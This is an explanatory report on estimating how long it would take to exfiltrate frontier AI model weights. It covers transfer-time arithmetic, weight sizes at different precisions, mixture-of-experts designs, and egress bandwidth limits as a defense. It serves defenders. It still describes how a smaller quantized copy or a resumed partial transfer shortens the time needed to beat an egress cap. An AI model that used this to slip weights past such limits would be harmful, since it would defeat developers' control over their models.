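# Estimating how long it would take to exfiltrate frontier model weights

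## What is being estimated and why the size of the weights matters

Exfiltration means copying data, without permission, out of the systems meant to hold it. An AI model's exfiltration time is how long an intruder would need to copy the model out of a data center over a network connection of known speed. Nobody calculates this time for most stolen data, because it is close to zero. But frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, are between hundreds of gigabytes and several terabytes in size, and copying one out can take hours or months, depending on the connection. The defender sets the connection's maximum speed and so partly controls the time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has treated exfiltration time as a line of defense since at least May 2025.

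### What an intruder would be copying

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or parts of words, and software splits the text into them first. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, gives a usual rate of about four tokens for every three words. The model calculates each prediction by multiplication and addition, using numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters over an enormous quantity of text until the model predicts well. The finished set of learned numbers is called the model's weights.

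Inference means running a trained model, and the machines that do it are called inference servers. These servers need access to the weights because they use them to compute each token. A customer's question goes into the data center and only the answer comes out, so the customer never receives the weights. Egress is data leaving a data center, or leaving a protected zone inside one. A 500-word answer produces roughly 3 kilobytes of egress. One terabyte of weights would be more than 300 million times larger.

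### Why a copy is worth stealing

The most obvious reason to steal a model's weights is to avoid the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief also avoids the data collection and research that went into the model. The thief would still have to pay for inference, but RAND put that at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These are 2024 figures and prices have changed since, but the gap is so wide that the exact prices hardly matter. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in the model's calculations. RAND's researchers thought an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

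The other reason is that the developer loses control over how a stolen model is used. Much of what keeps a commercial model from helping with dangerous work is separate from the weights, such as filters on questions and answers, logs, and staff who can close an account. As Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), someone who runs stolen weights on outside machines escapes all of these and can keep asking for as long as they like. For example, Anthropic sells Fable 5 with broad blocking filters, but lets only invited organizations use Mythos 5 because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the two models have identical weights. Anyone who copied the public model's weights would therefore also have the restricted model.

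The owner also cannot undo a theft. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, by 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The temptation to steal weights is probably growing too. According to a summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasoned in its August 2026 report that theft becomes comparatively more attractive as developers close the easier routes to a model's abilities. Stricter customer checks close one such route, and defenses against distillation (training a rival model on the first model's answers) close another.

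### Large secrets and small ones

Most secrets are tiny. A 16-character password takes up 16 bytes, and a page of research notes takes up about 3,000 bytes. Over a slow connection of one megabit per second, sending the password takes about an eighth of a millisecond and sending the page takes 24 milliseconds. Sending a terabyte of weights at the same speed takes about 93 days.

Slowing the connection further does not usefully protect the small secrets. To delay the theft of a page of notes by a single day, a defender would have to cut the connection to about a quarter of a bit per second, which would make it unusable. A page of notes is also about as large as one of the model's ordinary answers, so a limit on volume cannot block one without blocking the other. RAND drew the same contrast between weights and architecture. The architecture contains far less information, many more people need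 to know it, and it can leave over a network or in an engineer's memory, whereas a terabyte of weights is too large to memorize.

The arithmetic behind these figures is one division:

T = S / R

The transfer time T, from the first byte of weights leaving to the last, is the size of the weights S divided by the rate R at which data can leave. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so sending it over a connection that carries one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Doubling the size of the weights or halving the rate doubles the time.

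A defender can also use the formula to calculate how low the transfer rate must be for exfiltration to take a given time. For one terabyte to take at least 30 days, the rate R = S / T can be at most about 3.1 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. The formula does not show whether a company could operate under that limit.

T covers only the last stage of a theft, when an intruder who has already reached the weights sends them out. Of the six attack routes Anthropic worries about, five concern the earlier work of getting in and gaining privileges, through means such as compromised laptops or tampered software from suppliers. The intruder may have spent months inside before the transfer begins, and T excludes that time. The formula T = S / R also applies only to theft over a network, not to someone carrying a storage device out of the building, which guards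 and searches have to prevent.

### Bits, bytes and two kinds of terabyte

The units in this calculation are easier to get wrong than the division. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. People usually measure files in bytes and network speeds in bits per second. The abbreviations differ only in the capital B, with Gb for gigabit and GB for gigabyte. Mixing them up makes the estimate wrong by a factor of eight.

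Suppose a memo gives the size of a model's weights as "1000 Gb" and the daily limit on egress as 800 GB. "Gb" means gigabits, so the weights are 125 gigabytes and could leave in 3 hours and 45 minutes. If the writer meant gigabytes, the transfer would take 30 hours. A security team that responds within a working day would have ample time to stop the 30-hour transfer but would be too late to stop the shorter one. The same mistake is worse in a configuration file, because a cap intended as 100 megabits per second but entered as 100 megabytes per second lets data out eight times as fast as its designers believe.

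A second ambiguity is milder. In the decimal system a terabyte is 10^12 bytes, or one trillion. Computer memory comes in powers of two, and some software uses "terabyte" for 2^40 bytes, which is about 1.1 trillion and properly has the name tebibyte (TiB). The discrepancy grows with the prefix: it is about 7 percent for a gigabyte and 10 percent for a terabyte. Network speeds are always decimal. The four combinations give these times:

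| Size of the weights | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 gigabyte per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 terabyte (10^12 bytes) | 8,000 seconds (2 h 13 min) | 1,000 seconds (about 17 min) |
| 1 tebibyte (2^40 bytes) | 8,796 seconds (2 h 27 min) | 1,100 seconds (about 18 min) |

The ten percent difference rarely changes a conclusion, because the other inputs are so rough, but the factor of eight often does. From here on, sizes are in decimal bytes and rates in bits per second unless noted otherwise. Some limits are stated as a volume per day, and a rate of one megabit per second, sustained for 24 hours, moves 10.8 gigabytes.

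### Size as a defense

Two 2024 publications discussed how the size of model weights could make them harder to steal. One of RAND's technical assumptions was that frontier models already reached terabytes and would grow, making unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping all data sent out by the inference servers and argued that this might stop the weights from leaving even if an attacker completely controlled those servers. Greenblatt claimed little originality and expected that people in the field already knew the general idea.

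A year later, in May 2025, Anthropic reported doing something similar when it released Claude Opus 4. It restricted egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can flow out of the environments where the weights reside, and described this as "a more unique, experimental control." The restriction was one of more than 100 new security controls that came with what Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, a tier of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Many of the controls, such as requiring a second person to approve any access to the weights, were already established practice elsewhere.

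Anthropic called these controls preliminary and described two ways in which they work. A rate limit slows the copying and makes it easier to notice, because an intruder in a hurry has to use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can then block. Anthropic aimed to lower the limits over time until getting the weights out before anyone notices would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. Much of the appeal is that most security controls are there to keep intruders out, while this one is supposed to work after the others have failed. As of May 2025, Anthropic expected to reach this level of protection but did not claim to have done so.

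A company has to understand its outbound traffic before it can limit it, and Anthropic reported that doing this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It also described the controls as a step towards stricter ones, since it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

Anthropic's later statements are shorter. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists egress bandwidth controls first among ten notable security measures and describes them in one sentence, as making large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Anthropic used the same sentence that month in a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and again in April in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic dropped the word "preliminary" and the stronger language about theft being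 very difficult. "Slower" is a modest claim, since any limit makes a transfer slower. None of the three reports gives the limit or the time Anthropic needs to detect a transfer, so an outsider cannot put the company's own numbers into T = S / R. Anthropic has good reason to withhold these figures, because they would be useful to an attacker. The controls were still on the list in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying which six.

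The defenses described in all these reports are meant to stop only some attackers. Anthropic designed its program against most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It excludes nation-states with novel methods of attack, and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. A bandwidth limit might well hamper those attackers too, because they would have to copy the same amount of data, but Anthropic does not claim that its current limits would stop them.

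Anthropic's view on air gaps has shifted within a few months. In May 2026, it wrote in its public safety roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments, mostly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. In the formula, a perfect air gap sets R to zero, so no transfer over the network ever finishes. But RAND noted that the common uses of these models require them to be available online, so an isolated environment that serves customers will presumably still have some outbound path, and R will be above zero.

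### The quantities still to be pinned down

The example of one terabyte at one gigabit per second used round numbers. For a real model, S depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one occupies. An attacker might also make do with a smaller copy, so the calculation includes a shrink factor, k. R is uncertain because it depends on the cap a defender sets on a link, which can be far below the link's physical capacity.

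An attacker can also seldom use the full capped rate, because ordinary traffic takes up part of it and a sudden surge would attract attention. The usable share, f, is the fraction the attacker can fill with weights. With these two additions, the formula becomes T = S / (k × f × R). If the attacker in the example could fill only a tenth of the link, the transfer would take about 22 hours instead of 2.2.

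Whether 22 hours is long enough depends on the detection window, D, which is the time defenders need to notice a transfer and stop it. The limit is effective when T is longer than D. Of the main quantities (size, rate, usable share and detection window), only size is a property of the model.

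## How many bytes a frontier model's weights occupy

The size of a model's weights follows from a short formula:

S = N × b / 8 + overhead

S is the size in bytes, N is the number of parameters, and b is the number of bits per parameter, or precision. The overhead is mainly the scaling factors that low-precision files need, and it adds at most about an eighth to the size in the formats described below.

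Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes a convenient example because it is one of the largest models that anyone can download. The model card (the description a developer publishes with a model) for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Before overhead, that gives three possible sizes:

| Bits per parameter | Bytes per parameter | Size of 2.8 trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
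| 16 | 2 | 5.6 TB |
| 8 | 1 | 2.8 TB |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 TB |

So if we know a model's parameter count but not its precision, its file size and transfer time are both uncertain by a factor of four. At one gigabit per second, the 16-bit file would take 12.4 hours to send and the 4-bit file would take 3.1 hours.

### Sixteen, eight and four bits

Most of these formats work like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the rough magnitude, and some digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits, which allows 65,536 patterns. FP8, an 8-bit format, allows 256, and four bits allow only 16. The common 4-bit floating-point format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. INT4, another 4-bit format, uses evenly spaced whole numbers instead.

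Most weights in a real model are much closer to zero than to 0.5, so 4-bit values would be useless without scaling factors. The file groups the parameters into small blocks and stores one scaling factor per block, and the software multiplies every value in the block by that factor. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model of 23,550 parameters, describes the MXFP4 format, in which a block has 32 parameters and the scaling factor is a power of two. The scaling factor takes 8 bits, so a block occupies 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per parameter. For 2.8 trillion parameters, this raises the size from 1.4 TB to about 1.49 TB. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 and needs about 4.5 bits per parameter.

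The actual download of Kimi K3 is larger still, at 1.56 TB, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters belong to sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any one token. The remaining difference in size arises because Moonshot stores the experts in MXFP4 and the rest of the model in BF16. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a repackaging that leaves every expert parameter unchanged, is also about 1.56 TB. Its description lists the parts that stay at 16 bits, including the attention layers and the embeddings (the table that converts tokens into numbers).

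The dimensions on the model card are detailed enough to check this:

- Each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, and K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers. That makes 2.72 trillion parameters, which take 1.45 TB at 4.25 bits each.
- K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, of which about 49 billion are in the 16 experts it selects per layer. The other 55 billion or so are the part outside the experts, and at two bytes each they take 0.11 TB.

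The sum is 1.56 TB, which matches the download size. The 2 percent of parameters stored in 16-bit form take up 7 percent of the file.

Other developers mix precisions differently. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes one release that stores its experts at 4 bits, its attention layers and embeddings at 8, and its routers, which select the experts, at 16. A label such as "4-bit model" therefore describes most of the parameters but rarely all of them.

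### Sizes of models anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, usually on Hugging Face, so outsiders can check the formula against real file sizes. The table lists six large models from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Precision | Download size | Bytes per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 8-bit | 1.03 TB | 1.03 |
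| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion | Mostly 4-bit | 584 GB (repackaged) | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 4-bit experts, rest mostly 8-bit | 160 GB | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 4-bit experts, rest mostly 8-bit | 865 GB | 0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 4-bit experts, rest 16-bit | 1.56 TB | 0.56 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | November 2026 | 375 billion | 16-bit | 758 GB | 2.02 |

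The parameter counts and precisions for V4 come from the model card by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and NVIDIA describes the same mix of formats for V4 Pro. The two download sizes come from a weaker source, an unsigned web page titled *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture*, but they are about what one would expect from the formats.

In practice, a "4-bit" model takes about 0.54 to 0.58 bytes per parameter, roughly a tenth more than the nominal half byte. Precision can also matter more than the number of parameters. V4 Pro has over four times as many parameters as K2-Horizon 375B, but its file is only 14 percent larger.

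Kimi K2 Instruct's weights almost certainly occupy 1.03 TB. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025) reports 958.52 GB from a storage calculator, which would be slightly less than one byte per parameter for an 8-bit model with a trillion parameters. If the calculator counted in binary gigabytes, the size is 1.03 TB. Data on Kimi K2 Thinking, which also has a trillion parameters according to Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), support this explanation. The 4-bit repackaging by ubergarm, in *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, is 584 GB at an average of 4.549 bits per parameter, which implies 1.03 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would take 1.03 TB. "One trillion" is therefore a rounded figure, about 3 percent too low.

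The ratios in the last column also give a reasonable estimate of a model's file size when only its parameter count is known. GLM-5.1, another Chinese open-weight model, has 754 billion parameters, so it would take about 1.5 TB at 16 bits and about 420 GB in a mostly 4-bit format. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026) and would take between 550 GB and 2 TB, depending on the format. Moonshot AI's newest large Kimi model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as K3. It would take about 1.56 TB in K3's format, but Hugging Face labels it "8-bit precision", and a true 8-bit file would be about 2.8 TB.

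### Training checkpoints and the copy that counts

A developer usually has several copies of a model, and the largest can be 25 or more times the size of the smallest. The largest are training checkpoints, which the developer saves at intervals so that training can resume after a crash. A checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer state, which consists of running averages that the training algorithm uses to calculate how far to adjust each parameter.

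A common setup with Adam, for years the standard optimizer, stores 14 bytes per parameter: two for a 16-bit working copy of the parameter, four for a more precise copy, and four for each of two running averages. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one average instead of two for most parameters, so the total is about 10 bytes. Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, and DeepSeek used it for V4. These totals vary between companies because some store the averages at lower precision or leave out the working copy.

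| Copy of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint, Adam | about 14 | about 39 TB |
| Checkpoint, Muon | about 10 | about 28 TB |
| Weights to run, 16-bit | 2 | 5.6 TB |
| Weights to run, mostly 4-bit | about 0.56 | 1.56 TB |

Running a model does not require the optimizer state. A thief who wanted to train the model further would find the optimizer state convenient, but could restart the optimizer from scratch. The formula should therefore use the size of the weights needed for inference. A defender who used the 39 TB checkpoint instead would overestimate the transfer time by a factor of 25.

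The choice between a 16-bit copy and a 4-bit copy is less obvious, because the smaller one might be a worse model. Published comparisons show little difference for large models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares an 8-bit version of the model with one whose experts were reduced to 4 bits. The smaller version used about 57 percent as much memory, saving 276 GB, and its average score over eleven tasks fell from 78.95 to 78.19. The largest losses, about 2.5 points, were on two sets of mathematics problems.

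The *K2-Horizon* report separates two possible causes of such losses: 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, the intermediate results a model calculates while running, which are not part of the stored file. Its 375B model lost an average of 0.74 points over three benchmarks when both were at 4 bits. With 4-bit weights and 8- or 16-bit activations, it had no measurable loss, although three benchmarks are not many. The two smallest models in the same family, with 3.7 billion and 0.9 billion parameters, lost 6.9 and 5.3 points in one 4-bit format. Frontier models are much larger than these, so a defender should probably assume that a good 4-bit copy is about as useful to a thief as the original.

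Kimi K3 has no larger public version to compare. When a user asked for a 16-bit release in a Hugging Face thread called *BF16 when?*, others replied that none existed. Moonshot had used quantization-aware training, in which the model calculates with rounded weights during training so that it learns to work with them. Moonshot started this only at supervised fine-tuning, a late stage in which a model learns from example answers, so it must have had higher-precision weights before then and may still have them. DeepSeek has published a version of V4 Pro from before these late stages, with its experts at 8 bits instead of 4. That file should be nearly twice as large as the finished model's.

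When a company has several complete copies, S should be the size of the smallest one that works well, because an intruder who can reach it has no reason to take a larger one. This is often the copy on the inference servers. RAND warned that the effective size of weights was very uncertain because companies commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). The shrink factor k then covers only any further reduction by the attacker. If S is already the size of a 4-bit copy, setting k to 4 for the change from 16 bits would count the same saving twice.

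### What is known about closed models

Companies that keep their weights private usually keep the parameter counts private too. Two public statements give some idea of the sizes involved.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have three trillion parameters and that Grok 5 will have six trillion. He did not say how many bits each parameter takes. At 4 to 8 bits, Grok 4 would occupy 1.5 to 3 TB and Grok 5 would occupy 3 to 6 TB, plus overhead. At 16 bits, they would occupy 6 and 12 TB. Musk is in a position to know the parameter counts, but outsiders have no file or technical report to check them against.

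Anthropic has disclosed less about its models but more about S. Its phrase "multi-terabyte model weights" gives the size directly, so using it requires no guess about precision. Read literally, it means at least 2 TB. The number of parameters is still unknown, because 2 TB could be one trillion parameters at 16 bits, two trillion at 8 bits, or about 3.6 trillion in a mostly 4-bit format. It is also unclear whether Anthropic meant the copy on its inference servers or a larger master copy. If it meant a 16-bit master copy of 2 TB, a 4-bit version would be under 600 GB.

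Outside estimates add little to these disclosures. A typical estimate of 1 to 10 TB comes from multiplying Musk's parameter counts by half a byte or one byte per parameter and checking the result against Anthropic's phrase, so it does not independently confirm either. The 1 TB figure often used in discussions of egress limits is also a rough assumption, and Anthropic's wording suggests it is now too low for at least some companies.

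Another approach is to reason from open models. If a leading closed model has at least as many parameters as Kimi K3, its weights occupy at least about 1.5 TB at 4 bits per parameter. That assumption is plausible but uncertain, because better data and longer training can improve a model without making it larger. Prices and response speeds are even less informative about size. They depend heavily on how many parameters the model uses for each token, which in K3 is under 4 percent of the total, while a thief has to copy all of them.

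It seems fair to assume that the weights of a closed frontier model in late 2026 occupy about 1.5 to 6 TB. This range covers Grok 4 and Grok 5 at 4 to 8 bits per parameter, a model of K3's size, and the lower part of what "multi-terabyte" could mean. A company judging its own limits doesn't need this range because it can look up the size of its files.

### A private adapter on a public model

The formula can be badly misleading when part of a model is already public. Suppose a small team downloads Kimi K3 and trains a private adapter for it, a small set of additional parameters that changes how the base model behaves. Adapters are commonly 10 to 200 MB. Suppose also that the team's normal AI use sends out about 5 GB a week, or 0.7 GB a day, and that its outbound limit is exactly that.

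S should include only the data that the thief cannot get elsewhere. Here, the thief can download the base model from Hugging Face, as the team did, and has to steal only the adapter. At 0.7 GB a day, a 10-megabyte adapter takes 20 minutes and a 200-megabyte one takes just under seven hours. Stealing the complete 1.56 TB model through this connection would take about six years.

An egress limit would do little to protect this team's adapters because, like a password or a page of research notes, they are small, even though the model they modify is enormous. To make the theft of even the larger adapter take 30 days, the team would have to cut its outbound traffic to 6.7 megabytes a day, about 1 percent of what it normally sends.

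### A copy missing its last tenth

A thief who gets a tenth of a model's weights does not get a tenth of their value, because every token passes through the model's layers in order, and each layer works on the results of the one before. Some other stolen data is worth roughly as much as the share taken. For example, a tenth of a customer database still exposes a tenth of the customers.

Suppose defenders cut off a transfer of Kimi K3 at 90 percent, and the missing tenth is the end of the model. The thief has 1.4 TB but lacks the last 156 GB, which holds about nine of the 93 layers and the final step that turns the model's internal numbers into a token. Without these, the copy cannot produce normal text. If the missing tenth instead consisted of experts scattered through the model, the copy might still run with some adjustment, but it would do worse whenever it would have used a missing expert.

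Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy of the weights is far less valuable than a full one, and in their model of an attack the thief fails if the defender detects the transfer before it finishes. The assumption seems right for a thief who wants a working model immediately. It is less certain for a thief with enough computing power to train replacements for the missing parts, though that could be expensive and the result might be worse than the original.

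The assumption makes little difference to T if the missing part is small. If 90 percent of the file were as useful as all of it, the transfer would take 10 percent less time, whereas storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the time by a factor of four. If half the file were enough, the transfer would take half as long.

The part already stolen also remains useful after the transfer stops. A thief who regains access needs only the remaining 156 GB, so S for the second attempt is a tenth of the original, as long as the developer still has that version of the weights on its servers.

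## How mixture-of-experts designs and parameter trends change the size

Most of the largest models of 2026 use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which stores many times more parameters than it uses for any one token. The compute needed to run such a model depends mostly on the parameters in use, but a thief has to copy all the stored ones. MoE is therefore one reason frontier weights are so large. Falling numerical precision has reduced the storage needed per parameter, so the size of future weights depends on which trend is faster.

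### How a layer chooses its experts

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which modifies the list of numbers that represents each token. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, the feed-forward part is one large network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

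DeepSeek described one such design in detail in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In DeepSeek-V3, a token is a list of 7,168 numbers, and an MoE layer handles it in four steps:

1. The router compares the token's numbers with a stored list for each of 256 experts and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores and rescales those scores so that they add up to one.
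3. Each selected expert processes the token and returns a new list of 7,168 numbers. A ninth expert, the shared expert, does the same for every token without being selected.
4. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its score, then adds the results to the shared expert's output and the token's original numbers.

As a formula, with u for the token's numbers, E for an expert and g for a rescaled score, the output is:

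h = u + E_shared(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

The next layer repeats this with its own router and its own 256 experts.

The other 248 experts in the layer are not used for this token, but the model still needs them because the next token will probably go to different experts. If the router used all experts equally often, each token would have a 248/256 chance of skipping a given expert. After 100 tokens, only about 4 percent of a layer's experts would still be unused, so a short answer could use nearly the whole model.

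Real routing is less even than that, because some experts specialize in certain kinds of text. But DeepSeek evened out the load during training by adjusting the experts' selection scores after each step, slightly down for overused experts and up for underused ones. As a result, there should be few experts, if any, that a thief could leave out without making the model worse.

### Counting the parameters of DeepSeek-V3

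The dimensions in the technical report are enough to calculate how many parameters belong to the experts. Each expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 parameters, or about 44 million in total. The model has 61 layers, and all but the first three are MoE layers.

| | Experts per layer | MoE layers | Parameters in experts | Everything else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored | 257 | 58 | 656 billion | about 15 billion | 671 billion |
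| Used for each token | 9 | 58 | 23 billion | about 14 billion | 37 billion |

"Everything else" includes the attention parts, the embeddings and the three dense layers. The model uses nearly all of it for every token, so the two figures in that column are almost the same. Experts make up 98 percent of the stored parameters but only 62 percent of the active ones.

When a developer doesn't publish the dimensions, two equations give a rough estimate of the same split. Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier model from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, with two of eight experts active in each layer. If a is the number of parameters that every token uses and e is an eighth of the expert parameters, then a + 8e = 47 billion and a + 2e = 13 billion, so e is about 5.7 billion and a is about 1.7 billion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a at about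 5 billion and e at 5.25 billion, but those figures would make the active total 15.5 billion, not 13 billion. The guide is right that a server has to hold all 47 billion parameters in memory, which is what matters here.

### Eighteen times longer than which model?

DeepSeek-V3 stores 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. At equal precision, copying it therefore takes 18 times as long as copying a dense model with the same number of active parameters. At 8 bits per parameter and one gigabit per second, copying DeepSeek-V3 takes about an hour and a half, compared with about five minutes for the dense model.

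This comparison holds computation per token roughly constant, because that depends on active parameters, but a dense model with 37 billion parameters would be much weaker than V3. In DeepSeek's own comparison, V3's base model did better on most tests than Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. It scored 87.1 against 84.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of mathematics problems. V3 has only 1.7 times as many parameters as the Llama model, so at equal precision it would take 1.7 times as long to copy.

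Mixtral, by contrast, would take less time to steal than Llama 2 70B, a dense model, if both were stored at the same precision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* rates the two models equal in quality, but Llama 2 70B is about one and a half times as large.

For a model of a given ability, an MoE design does not make theft much slower and may even make it faster. But it lets a developer store far more parameters for the same running cost, and developers have used this to build larger models. Greenblatt mentioned this possibility in the 2024 proposal for Redwood Research, noting that it might make upload limits more practical.

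### Total and active parameters since 2023

The ratio of total to active parameters rose quickly until 2025. Since then it has varied between models without a clear direction:

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total divided by active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 11 |
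| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 32 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 20 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 16 |

The figures for Trinity Large come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), and those for Mistral Large 4 come from *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

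The early rise came from a change in how developers divide the experts. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), when there are only a few large experts, they tend to learn the same common skills, and a router can combine them only in coarse ways. Later designs have hundreds of small experts per layer, so the router can select a small fraction that suits each token.

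The share of experts used for each token is still falling, even though the ratio in the table is not. DeepSeek-V3 uses 3.1 percent of its experts, while Kimi K3 uses 1.8 percent (16 of 896). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to a late stage of training, warns against confusing this share with the share of parameters in use. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, uses about 2.1 percent of its experts for each token but 4.3 percent of its parameters. More than half of K3's 104 billion active parameters are outside the selected experts, so even if it selected just one expert per layer, its ratio of total to active parameters could not exceed about 50. There is also some evidence that very sparse models reason less well than their general language skills would suggest, which gives developers another reason to keep the active part large.

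DeepSeek V4 Pro has 2.4 times as many total parameters as V3, but only a third more active parameters. The added size came from its experts. *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial summary of the published configuration, lists 61 layers and 7,168 numbers per token for both models. DeepSeek raised the number of selectable experts per layer from 256 to 384 and widened each from 2,048 to 3,072. It also turned the first few dense layers into MoE layers, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each expert now has 66 million parameters, so 384 experts in each of 61 layers hold 1.55 trillion, nearly the whole model.

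### Growth, shrinkage and growth again

Parameter counts have not grown steadily. Erdil (2024) traced their history in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had 1.8 trillion, a figure that OpenAI has not confirmed. Growth had therefore slowed to a factor of ten in just under three years.

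Then the leading models became smaller. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. One reason was that demand for AI products jumped after GPT-4, so developers trained smaller models, which were cheaper to run, on more text or on the outputs of larger models. Research had also shown that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they learned from. And models had begun to write long chains of reasoning before answering, which made the cost of each token more important.

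Erdil made these rough estimates from prices and response speeds, and said the GPT-4o figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The method also assumes that GPT-4o has the same ratio of total to active parameters as GPT-4. If OpenAI had moved to a sparser design, as DeepSeek did in the same period, GPT-4o could have been just as fast and cheap with more total parameters. There is therefore better evidence for a drop in active parameters than for a drop in the number of bytes a thief would have to copy.

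In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80 percent probability that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Outsiders can't check this for closed models, but some developers have certainly returned to multi-trillion-parameter sizes. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* that MiniMax, another Chinese company, was building a model with 2.7 trillion parameters.

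xAI has announced the largest numbers. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article, Musk said in April that the company was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. Musk did not say which of them would become Grok 5, and by early December xAI had released neither under that name. Meanwhile, the Grok model that customers were using had become smaller. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported in June that a new model with 1.5 trillion parameters was about three times the size of the production model. That puts the production model at around half a trillion, a sixth of the figure Musk gave for Grok 4.

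Another way to estimate the size of a closed model is to test how well it recalls obscure facts. One researcher fitted a curve to open models, whose sizes are public, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed ones. The results were about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a critical review titled *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*. This method has an advantage over using prices because factual knowledge follows total parameters more closely than active ones. In the open MoE models, total parameters explained 79 percent of the variation in knowledge, compared with 51 percent for active parameters.

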